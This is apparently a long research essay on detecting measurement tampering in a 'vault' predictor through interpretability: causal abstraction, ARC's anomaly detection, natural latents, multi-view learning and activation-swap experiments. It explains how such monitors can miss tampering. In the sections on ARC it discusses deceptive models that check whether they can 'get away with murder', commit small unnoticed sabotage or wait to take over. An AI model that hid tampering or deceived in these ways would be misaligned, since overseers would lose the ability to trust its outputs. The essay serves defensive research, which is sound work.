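Several explanations can fit a network that computes even a very simple function. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two bits. The researchers took two different algorithms for XOR, each a short sequence of logic gates, and looked for groups of neurons whose activations matched the intermediate gates. They found 159 mappings between gates and neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

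They also started from the network, listing the parts of it that could compute XOR on their own and then asking which logic gate each neuron in those parts might represent. They found 85 such parts, which had an average of more than 500 consistent readings each.

The median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one such mapping. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

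Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute between one and six logic gates at once, all from the same two inputs. The number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, and did not change significantly after that. They had expected a network with more tasks to use its neurons more efficiently. By analogy, a predictor that forecasts many measurements may leave fewer explanations open than one that forecasts a single measurement. But a vault predictor is vastly larger than these networks, and larger networks had more explanations.

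Someone who only wants to control a network may be happy with any explanation that predicts the effects of an edit, so having several explanations is not always a problem. Rob needs more than that. Suppose two explanations place the diamond in different groups of neurons, and both give the right answer on trusted programs. They may still give different answers on a new program, and then whether the alarm goes off depends on which explanation he happened to use.

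### Allow only linear maps

The most common restriction is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. This restriction rules out the lookup tables in the proof and, as the experiment with A, B and C showed, can reveal real differences in structure. The restriction assumes that the predictor stores the fact as one or a few directions in its activations, and that later layers use it in that form.

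For language models, this is a reasonable working assumption. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no large pretrained language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear representation. But they also mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. If a predictor stored the diamond in a similar way, a linear test could miss a fact that every forecast uses.

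Linear maps can also find a shared fact where there is none. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains how with an example from grammar. An English language model writes "is" after "the key next to the counter" and "are" after "the keys next to the counter", so some direction in its activations controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose we add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but give it no outgoing connections. The model's behaviour does not change. We then choose a linear map with a variable that lies at 45 degrees between the new neuron and the direction that controls the verb. If we replace this variable with its value from a sentence about a woman, the difference in gender also shifts the activations along the verb's direction. The verb can then change from "is" to "are", as if the model used the subject's gender to choose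 it.

The neuron in this example is artificial, but the researchers found the same effect in trained models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. Their maps were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation, but not sufficient.

This matters for the vault because a predictor that handles each measurement separately may still contain a readable record of whether the diamond is there. Suppose another direction in the same layer pushes all three forecasts up or down together. A linear map could combine the two, and the test would then identify a diamond state that controls every forecast, even though the predictor never uses its record of the diamond to control them all. Ruling this out requires evidence that the direction carrying the record affects the forecasts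 on its own.

### Compare with a random network

Another safeguard is to run the same search on a network with random weights. If the map does just as well there, its score is weak evidence of what the trained network learned. The 100% scores on the name task fail this check.

The comparison makes the doubtful assumption that the map could contribute about as much in the trained network as in the random one. The two smallest Pythia models never learned the name task, and non-linear maps scored lower on them after training than before it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest that late in training the activations of these models bunch together in a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the information it needs. Subtracting the random network's score from the trained network's therefore does not reliably measure how much of the algorithm the network itself carries out,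 so the control is more useful for detecting a worthless result than for confirming a good one.

### Require the map to work on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition of "implements". In their view, if a map allows perfect control of a network, the network does implement the algorithm in one sense. They add that a claim can be true in this sense and still explain very little.

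Their own example is a circuit for comparing two equalities. It computes whether the first pair is equal, but nothing uses the result, and a separate component computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. With a suitable recoding, this circuit counts as implementing the algorithm that checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. But to imitate a change in the first result, an experimenter has to rewrite the function that produces the final answer. In the vault, the equivalent would be a predictor that computes whether the diamond is there but doesn't use the result.

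Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should also predict what happens on untried inputs. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If she really does this by judging each pair and then comparing the two judgements, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. An explanation based on a contrived recoding gives no reason to expect this.

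The name task provides some evidence that this requirement works. The main experiment used the same names in the training and test sentences. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names in the two sets, even complex maps failed on the random version of the largest Pythia model. On the trained version, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. The requirement therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one without restricting the maps to linear ones. It would not distinguish the shared network from the two-copy network, because the rotation that merges the two copies works on every input.

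Together, the restrictions make the claim about the vault specific enough for an experiment to disprove. For example, a researcher could claim that one direction in a certain layer, found with some of the easy templates, controls all three forecasts on programs built from other easy templates, and that the same search fails on a random network. Even if this were true, the direction might stand for either the diamond or good-looking readings, and the predictor might compute it once or keep several copies consistent.

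The requirement is also hardest to apply to untrusted programs, where it matters most. To score an interchange intervention, a researcher must know what the algorithm would output. For the vault, this depends on whether the diamond is there and which measurements someone has tampered with, and nobody knows either for untrusted programs. A researcher can test the map on held-out trusted programs, but relying on it for untrusted programs means assuming that the predictor handles them with the same internal structure.

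## The case that untrusted inputs are handled by different structure

People choose trusted inputs because they are easy to judge, and inputs that are easy for people may also be easy for the predictor. Roger and colleagues describe their trusted set as a "restricted easy part" of the data. If the predictor can handle easy inputs with a quick check and needs step-by-step simulation only for hard ones, a search on trusted inputs may find only the quick check.

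### When a cheap check is enough

Suppose that in every trusted program the protector only adds objects to the end of the list, and the robber only removes them from the end. The diamond starts at the front, so it survives if the robber removes no more objects than the protector added. A predictor could then forecast all three readings by counting, without tracking which objects are in the vault.

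Counting additions and removals fails on the program with the rock. The protector puts the rock in front of the diamond, so the robber, who takes the last object, takes the diamond. The count is still one addition and one removal, which wrongly suggests that the diamond is safe. The predictor can't rely on the count for such programs, because if the protector adds the rock but leaves the functions alone, the hardness reading is good and the other two are bad. To predict that, it needs something closer to running the code.

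A detector that reads the count would therefore classify the program with the rock as safe. If the predictor stops counting on unfamiliar code, the detector has nothing to read, even when the diamond is safe. Tests on trusted programs would not expose the mistake, because on all of them the count matches the fact and controls all three forecasts.

The example is hypothetical, but trained models do learn simple checks. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studied models that track a series of rearrangements. Some learned to combine the rearrangements in full, while others first computed the parity (whether the total number of swaps is even or odd) and then worked out the rest. Parity alone determines the final order of two objects, but it rules out only half of the 120 possible orders of five. Someone who studied such a model only on two objects could easily mistake the parity computation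 for the whole method.

Difficulty also affects how soon a model settles on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final multiple-choice answer partway through its written reasoning, and compared them with a second model that read only the text. On questions that mostly need recall, the probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer almost from the start, long before the second model could. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the second model improved at nearly the same rate. The difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

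This supports the premise that easy questions need less work, but it doesn't show that the model stores its answers differently, because a longer computation can produce an answer stored in the same way. The same probes, trained on the recall questions, also worked on the science questions.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, looked more directly at internal structure. He measured how much each of about 79,000 connections in the language model Gemma-2-2b matters for addition, separately for 64 combinations of number lengths. The combinations fell into about five families that relied on the connections to different degrees. In one family, for example, the longer number came first, and in another it came second. Swapping the two numbers leaves the sum unchanged, but in some cases it changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.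 The families merged into one under a looser standard of similarity, however, and Sun concluded that no two combinations used entirely different parts of the model.

A predictor may also run several methods at once. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, review evidence that language models contain many parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another goes directly from Dallas to Austin. In GPT-2 Small, if experimenters suppress a component that copies a name into the answer, components in later layers take over. A vault predictor could similarly run both the count and a simulation on every program, with the count dominating on easy programs and the simulation on hard ones.

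### Nanobots and the usual reason

Someone who could follow every step of the predictor would still have to decide which steps count as usual. Dávid Matolcsi, who worked on this problem at the Alignment Research Center until January 2025, doubts that anyone can draw that line correctly. Suppose the training data contain no nanobots, and a robber then builds a swarm of them to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, so the diamond drops back into place before it leaves the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would count this rescue as usual and sensor tampering as unusual.

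His example is a problem for one of the Alignment Research Center's explanations. The Center ruled out even a perfect replica because the theft violently disturbs the atoms. In the nanobot case the diamond is also greatly disturbed, and a carefully engineered response puts it back. Whether this rescue passes the test depends on which regularity the predictor uses. It fails, along with the replica, if the explanation found in the predictor is "nothing moved the diamond", but passes if the explanation is "this lump of atoms holds together".

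Matolcsi and his colleagues agreed that some harmless but unprecedented events would set off the alarm, but they disagreed about how often. He expected constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while others thought only more outlandish events would cause them. He was not sure the disagreement was real, since nobody had a working algorithm whose behaviour they could predict. That problem remains. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by a staff member at the Alignment Research Center, says that much of the Center's programme has changed since Matolcsi wrote, but that nobody has turned the detection of unusual mechanisms into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

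In his interview with Filan, Mark Xu faced a similar objection, in which an AI has always protected the diamond by building walls until the devil challenges it to a game of chess for the diamond. Xu agreed that winning at chess is probably a different mechanism from building a wall. He proposed testing less of the process, so that the diamond may stay in the vault for any reason as long as it then appears on camera for the normal reason. The Center tries to make this precise by proposing to look for the latest common cause of the sensor readings. Matolcsi discusses another proposal, to delete parts of the AI's plan and check whether the sensors still agree.

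Testing less would avoid flagging the nanobot rescue as tampering only if the predictor uses the same internal state for the rescued diamond as for an undisturbed one. If it uses separate machinery for swarms of nanobots, the path from diamond to camera may look unfamiliar too. The Alignment Research Center's general strategy uses only the fact that tampering is "weird", and the Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* concedes that this may not be enough.

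### A worst case over all the reasons

Paul Christiano, the Center's founder, set out the rule behind the glider test in a general form, which does not require anyone to know which reasons are bad. Suppose the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, which occur in the training data with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. Some may be bad, such as tampering, but people have prepared the data carefully enough to be confident that all the bad reasons together account for at most a share ε of the cases. The procedure then has three steps:

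1. Call a set S of reasons "plausibly good" if it covers at least 1 − ε of the effect, that is, if the probabilities in S add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N).
2. On a new input where the diamond appears safe, work out how much of that appearance each plausibly good set explains, and take the lowest value.
3. If some plausibly good set does not explain it, assume the worst and reject the plan.

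When a single reason k is responsible for the new case, the alarm goes off if k has a share of ε or less, because the other reasons then form a plausibly good set without it. For example, suppose that nobody comes to the vault in 90% of the training cases, a lock stops the thief in 9.98%, a guard dog does so in 0.01%, and someone tampers with the sensors in 0.01%. With ε = 0.01%, the procedure accepts cases where nobody comes or the lock stops the thief. It rejects cases of tampering, but also cases where the dog stops the thief.

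If the bound on bad reasons is correct, every bad reason is rare enough to set off the alarm, so the procedure makes only one kind of mistake: false alarms. Christiano's own example shows how bad these can get. Let ε be one in a billion, and let the diamond appear safe for a billion equally common reasons, perhaps a billion different rules for why objects stay where they are. Each reason has a share of exactly one in a billion. Leaving out any one of them still covers

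1 − 1/1,000,000,000 = 1 − ε

of the effect. Every reason is therefore suspect, and the procedure rejects every plan, including those that resemble the training data in every way.

Christiano considered this manageable. With ε at half a billionth, no set could leave out any of these reasons, and the false alarms would stop. But people would have to guarantee that tampering accounts for less than half a billionth of the training cases. In general, the bad reasons combined must be rarer than the rarest good reason the AI will need. Christiano also suggested having the AI propose a range of plans in which the reasons occur in roughly their usual proportions. Any plausibly good set would then explain nearly all of those plans.

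In the nanobot case, the alarm goes off however small ε is. A defence that never occurred in training has a share of zero, so the remaining reasons cover the whole effect.

This procedure also rejects everything if we can split reasons at will. We could split the 90% of cases in which nobody comes into billions of reasons, one for each pattern of noise in the first video frame, each with a share below ε. Merging reasons causes the opposite error. If we merge "the lock holds" and "someone tampers with the sensors" into "someone's action makes the readings look good", the merged reason has a share of 9.99%. Every plausibly good set must then include it, so the procedure accepts tampering.

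*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tries to avoid listing reasons altogether by measuring how much the model's handling of a new input depends on the same parameters as its handling of trusted inputs.

### The same structure with different behaviour

A deceptive model could exploit a broad definition of its usual reasons. An AI might constantly check whether it would get away with murder, much as the system in Xu's day-50 example checks the date. The answer is always no during training, but one day it is yes and the AI attacks, having run the same check all along.

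As a remedy, Xu proposed flagging any internal quantity that was effectively constant in training and then takes a new value. The check would trigger this rule, but so would many harmless changes. A model trained before 2024 might trigger it on New Year's Day 2024 because no date in its training data included that year.

Xu thought the rule could work if new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. After a million clean samples, an event that has never occurred is unlikely to have a probability much above one in a million, so flagging it should cause few false alarms. This estimate is good for a single rare event, but not for many combined. If there are a billion equally common reasons, a million samples reveal at most 0.1% of them, so at least 99.9% of new inputs would have a reason not seen before. Untrusted inputs make the problem worse because they come from a different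 distribution by design.

Christiano hoped to detect a deceptive model by looking at what makes its answers vary. In training, the model's answers change because its beliefs about the world change, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it starts to deceive people, the answers change because that decision changes, even though the same parts of the model produce them. Matolcsi pointed out that the decision may not have been fixed in training. If the model already committed small acts of sabotage that nobody noticed, the training data include the variation that is supposed to reveal deception. He also thought that a model which always does whatever best serves its long-term power would, in a sense, attack for its usual reason. Filan raised a similar worry about levels of description. At a very general level, a person learning a new board game may reason as before, but at that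 level an AI that is always waiting for its chance to take over also reasons as before when it acts.

The same problem can arise without any deception if a measurement predictor works through every vault program line by line. It then evaluates a replaced shine function with the same computation it uses for the original, and tampering changes only the values in that computation. A detector could flag any program that replaces a function, since we have assumed that trusted programs never do this. But one action in the dataset replaces the function that removes objects from the vault. If the protector uses this action to stop the robber, the diamond is safe and the detector raises a false alarm.

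### The incentive to reuse

However, the predictor also learns from untrusted inputs. The vault dataset has 5,000 trusted training programs and four times as many untrusted ones. Machinery that can follow the hard programs can also follow the easy ones, so using it for both would help a predictor with limited capacity. Sun similarly argues that a model that learned a separate algorithm for each task length would eventually run out of capacity. He also found that Gemma's accuracy dropped where its internal structure changed, so a more accurate predictor might have a more consistent structure than Gemma.

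Models can use the same mechanism for inputs that look different. Queloz and Beckmann describe a group of 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that adds ordinary numbers as well as months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is eight months after June, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The researchers who discovered this had expected separate circular representations for months and weekdays, which the model also has.

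The incentive is real, but it does not prove that the predictor reuses the fact a detector needs. The 28 neurons carry out a general procedure, and a vault predictor could likewise reuse only its procedure for running code. It could also keep the count, which requires almost no extra computation and gives the right forecasts on the trusted programs. Training rewards the predictor for forecasting the readings accurately, regardless of what its internal states represent. The incentive also applies only to training inputs, trusted or untrusted. If none of them contain nanobots, training has never rewarded the predictor for representing a diamond they rescued the same way it represents one that nobody touched.

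## Do the measurements themselves determine a shared fact?

Every accurate predictor, however it works, has to reproduce the statistics of the readings. If the vault's sensors nearly always agree, perhaps any model that explains the agreement must contain something equivalent to "the diamond is safe". *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind. The theorem makes precise the informal argument that agreement among sensors points to a common cause, and its conditions show where tampering undermines that argument.

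### Mediation and redundancy

Here, a latent is an unobserved variable used to explain the observations in a probabilistic model. The theorem concerns two properties that a latent Λ can have relative to measurements X₁ and X₂.

- **Mediation:** the measurements are independent given the latent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one measurement by seeing the other.
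- **Redundancy:** each measurement alone is enough to work out the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from any small chunk of the gas that contains a great many molecules, so the temperature is redundant. Once we know the temperature, the exact state of the molecules in one chunk gives practically no information about those in another chunk that is not too close, so the temperature also mediates between the chunks. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties a natural latent.

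Either property is easy to satisfy without the other. For example, a complete record of every molecule satisfies mediation, and a constant satisfies redundancy. To satisfy both, the latent must contain enough information to mediate but no more than redundancy allows.

### A mediator determines every redundant latent

The theorem states that if Λ mediates between the measurements and R is redundant over them, then Λ determines R. With two measurements and no approximation, the proof is short:

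1. Because R is redundant, R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
2. Fix a value of Λ. The measurements are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. These two quantities are also always equal. Independent quantities can only be always equal if neither varies, since otherwise they would sometimes take different values.
4. So R has a single value for each value of Λ.

Two natural latents over the same measurements therefore determine each other, because each is both a mediator and redundant. Wentworth and Lorell present this as a result about translation. Alice and Bob make the same forecasts but may explain them with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that explains all the dependence between the measurements. Alice could be a person and Bob a predictor.

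They also prove that, among mediators, only natural latents have this guarantee. X₁ is itself a mediator, because once we know X₁, learning it again tells us nothing more about X₂. Bob can therefore use X₁ as his latent, so for the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must be computable from X₁. The simpler rival to the glider model, in which sensor B fires at random after sensor A has fired, also uses the first measurement as its latent.

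Real measurements are noisy, so the theorem also has an approximate form. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit. The bound is

H(R | Λ) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

The mediation error is the information that the measurements still carry about each other once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing the less informative of the two measurements. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the recorded result. The mediation error is zero when Λ is the bias, so the bias determines the recorded result to within about 0.12 bits. The converse fails because the recorded result gives little information about the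 exact bias.

### Two sensors on a vault

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The diamond is safe half the time, and two sensors are each right 99% of the time, with independent errors. "Diamond safe" then mediates exactly. One reading reduces the uncertainty about it from 1 bit to

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

By the theorem, any latent that fully explains the sensors' agreement leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, which is close to what a detector needs.

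Now suppose tampering forces both sensors to read "safe" in 10% of cases, whether or not the diamond is there. If the diamond is gone, each sensor reads "safe" with a probability of 10% + 90% × 1% = 10.9%. If the readings were independent, both would be "safe" about 1.2% of the time (10.9% squared). Because tampering affects the sensors together, both read "safe" about 10% of the time, so "diamond safe" no longer mediates between the readings.

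A different latent variable, "appears safe", nearly makes the two sensors' readings independent once its value is known. It is true if the diamond is safe or someone has tampered. When it is false, the sensors err independently. When it is true, both almost always read "safe", so there is hardly any variation left to explain.

| Share of cases with tampering | Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
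|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Diamond safe", identical to "appears safe" | 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.1% | "Diamond safe" | 0.001 | 0.084 |
| 0.1% | "Appears safe" | Almost 0 | 0.081 |
| 10% | "Diamond safe" | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 10% | "Appears safe" | Almost 0 | 0.074 |

With 10% tampering, the theorem guarantees that every model that explains the readings determines "appears safe" to within about 0.15 bits. This is a good guarantee, but for the wrong latent. A model may also represent the diamond and the tampering separately, and that pair mediates too, but the theorem doesn't require it.

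When tampering occurs in only 0.1% of inputs, both latents score almost the same, and a researcher who tested for mediation and redundancy would accept either. The errors are averages over all inputs, so a rare difference barely changes them. With an allowed error of 0.16 bits, two yes-or-no latents can disagree on roughly 2% of inputs, which could include every case of tampering.

### Mixing in a second kind of input

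The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same forecasts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post by the same two researchers, shows that nearly identical forecasts may not be enough. Suppose a channel carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. About 50 bits of evidence would change either one's mind, which is very little compared with a million-bit message. Yet the entire message is a natural latent for Alice, while Bob's natural latent is empty.

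A person who has never considered tampering and a predictor that has learned to expect it could differ in a similar way. Even if both use natural latents, those latents might not correspond to each other.

A later post, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, looks more helpful. It proves that if a latent over a mixture stays natural when the proportions change, then it is also natural within each component. Ideally, one could find a latent that stays natural for any mix of trusted and untrusted inputs, and conclude that it works for both.

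In the two-sensor example, though, "appears safe" passes this test and "diamond safe" fails it. The cases fall into two components, those with tampering and those without. Without tampering, "appears safe" is the same as "diamond safe" and is approximately natural. With tampering, both readings are always good, so "appears safe" is always true and trivially natural. "Diamond safe" is not natural in the tampered cases because neither reading reveals it. The test also assumes that a latent has the same relation to the readings in every component. This is false for the diamond, because two good readings make it nearly certain that the diamond is there if there was no tampering, but no more likely than before if there was.

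### Noise and finer detail

Even without tampering, exact natural latents are rare. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"*, a 2026 post, relates them to two older ideas from information theory. Péter Gács and János Körner asked in 1973 for the largest variable that two observers can each compute with certainty from their own observation. In *The common information of two dependent random variables* (1975), Wyner asked how much information a variable must carry to make the two observations independent. An exact natural latent exists only if the two answers coincide.

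For untampered sensors that are each 99% accurate, the three answers differ widely. Any combination of readings can occur, so the observers can't be certain of agreeing on anything informative, and the first answer is 0 bits. The readings carry about 0.86 bits of information about each other. The simplest variable that makes the readings independent once it is known is "diamond safe" itself, which carries about 0.98 bits of information about the pair.

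*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, the 2026 sequel, derives a rule that connects these quantities. Call whatever the second reading adds to our knowledge of the latent, after we have seen the first, the second reading's remainder, and define the first reading's remainder likewise. For any latent and any pair of readings,

sum of the remainders = (information the latent carries about the pair − information the readings share) + mediation error.

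In the example, the total is (0.98 − 0.86) + 0 = 0.12 bits, or 0.06 per sensor. No other latent that mediates exactly could have a smaller total. Better sensors would bring the total closer to zero, so a yes-or-no fact is a favourable case.

The result is less favourable when the shared fact is a matter of degree. Suppose two people each roll the same die many times to estimate its unknown bias. The second person's rolls double the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and adds half a bit of information about the bias. As the number of rolls grows, this remainder settles at about half a bit instead of disappearing.

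Mediation is also harder to achieve when the measurements are rich. The same sequence of posts gives the example of an elephant in a room with cameras in opposite corners, one showing its front and the other its back. To make the two video feeds independent, a latent might have to specify the elephant's position very precisely, which is far more than "there is an elephant". Similarly, two images of a safe diamond in a vault would both depend on the lighting, so "diamond safe" would not explain everything they have in common, though it can mediate between two yes-or-no alarms.

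### Learning a hidden label from three views

Multi-view learning treats several observations as views of one hidden truth. If the views are independent given the truth, their statistics can reveal it without labels. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) build on Dawid and Skene's 1979 method for estimating observers' error rates. They prove that three such views are enough to recover how common each class is and how the views behave in each class; two are not enough.

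A simple case shows why the third view matters. Let the diamond be safe half the time, and let sensor i have the same accuracy pᵢ whether it is safe or not. Write aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1. If sensors i and j agree in a share qᵢⱼ of cases, then independence gives

2qᵢⱼ − 1 = aᵢaⱼ.

With two sensors this is one equation in two unknowns. Agreement in 98.02% of cases fits two sensors that are right 99% of the time, but also one perfect sensor and one that is right 98.02% of the time. A third sensor gives three equations, and then

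a₁² = (2q₁₂ − 1)(2q₁₃ − 1) / (2q₂₃ − 1).

If every pair agrees 98.02% of the time, each factor is 0.9604, so a₁ is either 0.98 or −0.98. The first sensor is then right either 99% or 1% of the time, and the data fit both possibilities. The statistics separate the cases into two groups but don't determine which group has the diamond. Steinhardt and Liang resolve this with a "seed model", which a few labelled examples can provide. For a vault, trusted inputs could serve that purpose.

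Their result doesn't require the new data to resemble the training data, as long as the views stay independent. In one experiment, they built images of handwritten digits by taking every third pixel from each of three pictures of the same digit, which guarantees independent views. They trained a classifier on these images, then changed the brightness of the test images to different degrees. From 10,000 unlabelled test images, their method accurately estimated how badly the classifier performed.

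This is an attractive property for a detector, but coordinated tampering breaks the independence it relies on. Suppose a vault has three of the 99% accurate sensors, and tampering forces all of them to read "safe" in 10% of cases. The best two-class explanation of the readings then nearly matches whether the diamond appears safe. The method would estimate that the diamond is safe about 55% of the time and that each sensor is about 99% accurate, when the true figures are 50% and 94%.

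Steinhardt and Liang allow some dependence between the views, as long as the views are independent given a finer variable, such as which way a 4 is written. For the vault, this variable could record both whether the diamond is there and any tampering. But each of its values must produce a sufficiently distinct pattern in every view, and the amount of data needed grows without limit as the patterns become alike. Perfect tampering produces the same readings with or without the diamond, so no amount of data would separate those cases. Steinhardt and Liang left open whether their approach can work when the views are only partly independent.

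### The readings in the vault dataset

Roger and colleagues name multi-view learning as one of their inspirations but say that it can't easily be adapted to measurement tampering. Multi-view methods usually try to recover all of a complex hidden truth. A tampering detector needs to recover only a small part of it, such as whether the diamond is there, but the rest also makes the readings correlate. For example, one kind of action replaces the vault with a fake that has similar properties to a vault with a diamond in it, so several readings may all look good because of the fake rather than the diamond.

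The untrusted training set shows how strong such connections are. The diamond is gone in the fake positives, which make up 10% of programs. The researchers' description suggests that it is also almost always gone when all three readings are bad (35% of programs) or mixed (15%, split equally among the six possible patterns). If it is always gone in those cases, a given reading is good in 29% of the programs without a diamond. If the readings were independent, all three would be good in 2.5% of these programs, but all three are actually good in 17%. Roger and colleagues chose these proportions, so the exact gap is artificial, but any successful tampering creates a gap of the same kind.

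Unlike multi-view methods, their detectors also have the text of the program. The text might distinguish real from fake positives when the readings can't, and it changes what the theorem implies about the predictor.

### A predictor that sees the whole situation

The theorem concerns latents that explain why measurements depend on each other in a probabilistic model. A vault program determines all three readings, so once the program is given, there is no uncertainty in them and no dependence left for a latent to explain. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an accurate predictor that handles each measurement separately.

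We can still apply the theorem to parts of a network. If a predictor computes all its forecasts from the activations in one layer, those activations fix every forecast and therefore mediate between them. They must then determine any fact that can be worked out from each forecast alone. This is a weak result, because the same is true of the program text. It doesn't show that a probe could read the fact easily, or that the predictor uses the fact to make its forecasts.

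The theorem also does not distinguish one copy of a fact from two, because it compares the information in variables, not the effects of changing them. In the two-copy network, each copy of a AND b is a natural latent over the outputs, even though overwriting that copy changes only one output.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest why a network might represent natural latents anyway. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so they expect systems that predict some observations from others through a narrow channel to use it often. This is an intuition, not part of their theorem. A vault predictor works from the program rather than from other readings, and a narrow channel needs to carry only the three forecasts, which are identical for real and fake positives. A predictor that compressed as much as possible would therefore discard, at that point, the information about whether the diamond is really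 there, although it might have computed it earlier to get the forecasts right.

To apply the theorem to a trained network, someone would have to show that particular activations, without the rest of the input, meet the theorem's conditions. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a 2024 post, says that a network's concepts could in principle be totally different from ours, but that this is unlikely. A network may also keep separate versions of one concept. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, report that language models can do this when a concept appears in several forms in their training data, such as the same fact in English and Swahili.

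## Do trained models share intermediate results across predictions?

The statistics of the readings don't reveal how a predictor computes them, so researchers have to look inside trained networks. A network may contain a fact without using it, as *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) points out. The most direct test of sharing is therefore to change one internal state and see whether several predictions change to match.

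### One swap, sixteen questions

The broadest test of this kind comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026. For each word, they looked for a direction in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They found these directions by measuring how small changes to the activations affect the output, averaged over a thousand texts. They could then measure how strongly the activations pointed towards "France" and "China" and swap the two values without changing anything else.

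When the researchers applied this swap to different questions about France, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They repeated the test for countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions and twelve swaps per category, or 192 trials in all. The expected answer became the model's top choice in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap.

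Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its direction before the swap. For numbers, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model processes them differently or whether the chosen directions don't capture how it represents them.

In these questions the text contained the word "France", so the model didn't have to infer it, whereas a vault predictor would have to infer that the diamond is there. A second experiment used prompts that left the intermediate step unstated, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated step, such swaps succeeded 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

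Swapping the intermediate concept "spider" took effect earlier than swapping the answer "8" directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. The model therefore does seem to infer the animal and then use it, and the effect doesn't seem to come from a trace of the answer in the "spider" direction. However, each prompt checks only one prediction, so this experiment doesn't show that several predictions share the inferred animal.

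### One inferred fact, six tasks

A third experiment in the same paper is the most similar to the vault. The model read a passage in a language such as Spanish, which the passage never named, and was then given one of several tasks that depend on the language. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations at the words of the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
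|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

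Across eight passages, the answers changed on essentially every trial in the first four tasks and were largely unaffected in the last two. "Spanish" was about equally visible in the activations in all six tasks, so a probe would have found it in each one, although only four depended on the state that the researchers changed.

*J-Space*, a commentary on the paper, concludes that the model seems to have at least two routes for using the same fact. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the model inferred the language once and then read the result from two places. The swap affected only the question, so the model could still draw on unchanged activations from the Spanish text when it continued the passage.

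An experiment on line lengths is harder to explain that way, because the researchers applied the swap at every position. When they asked how long a line was, the model normally answered 46 characters. When they swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, it answered 65. When the model continued the text instead, it broke the line at about the right length, and the same swap had no effect. The number words were also almost absent from the activations during this task. The model must have some measure of the line's length to break it correctly, so it apparently keeps that measure in a different form from the one it uses to answer questions.

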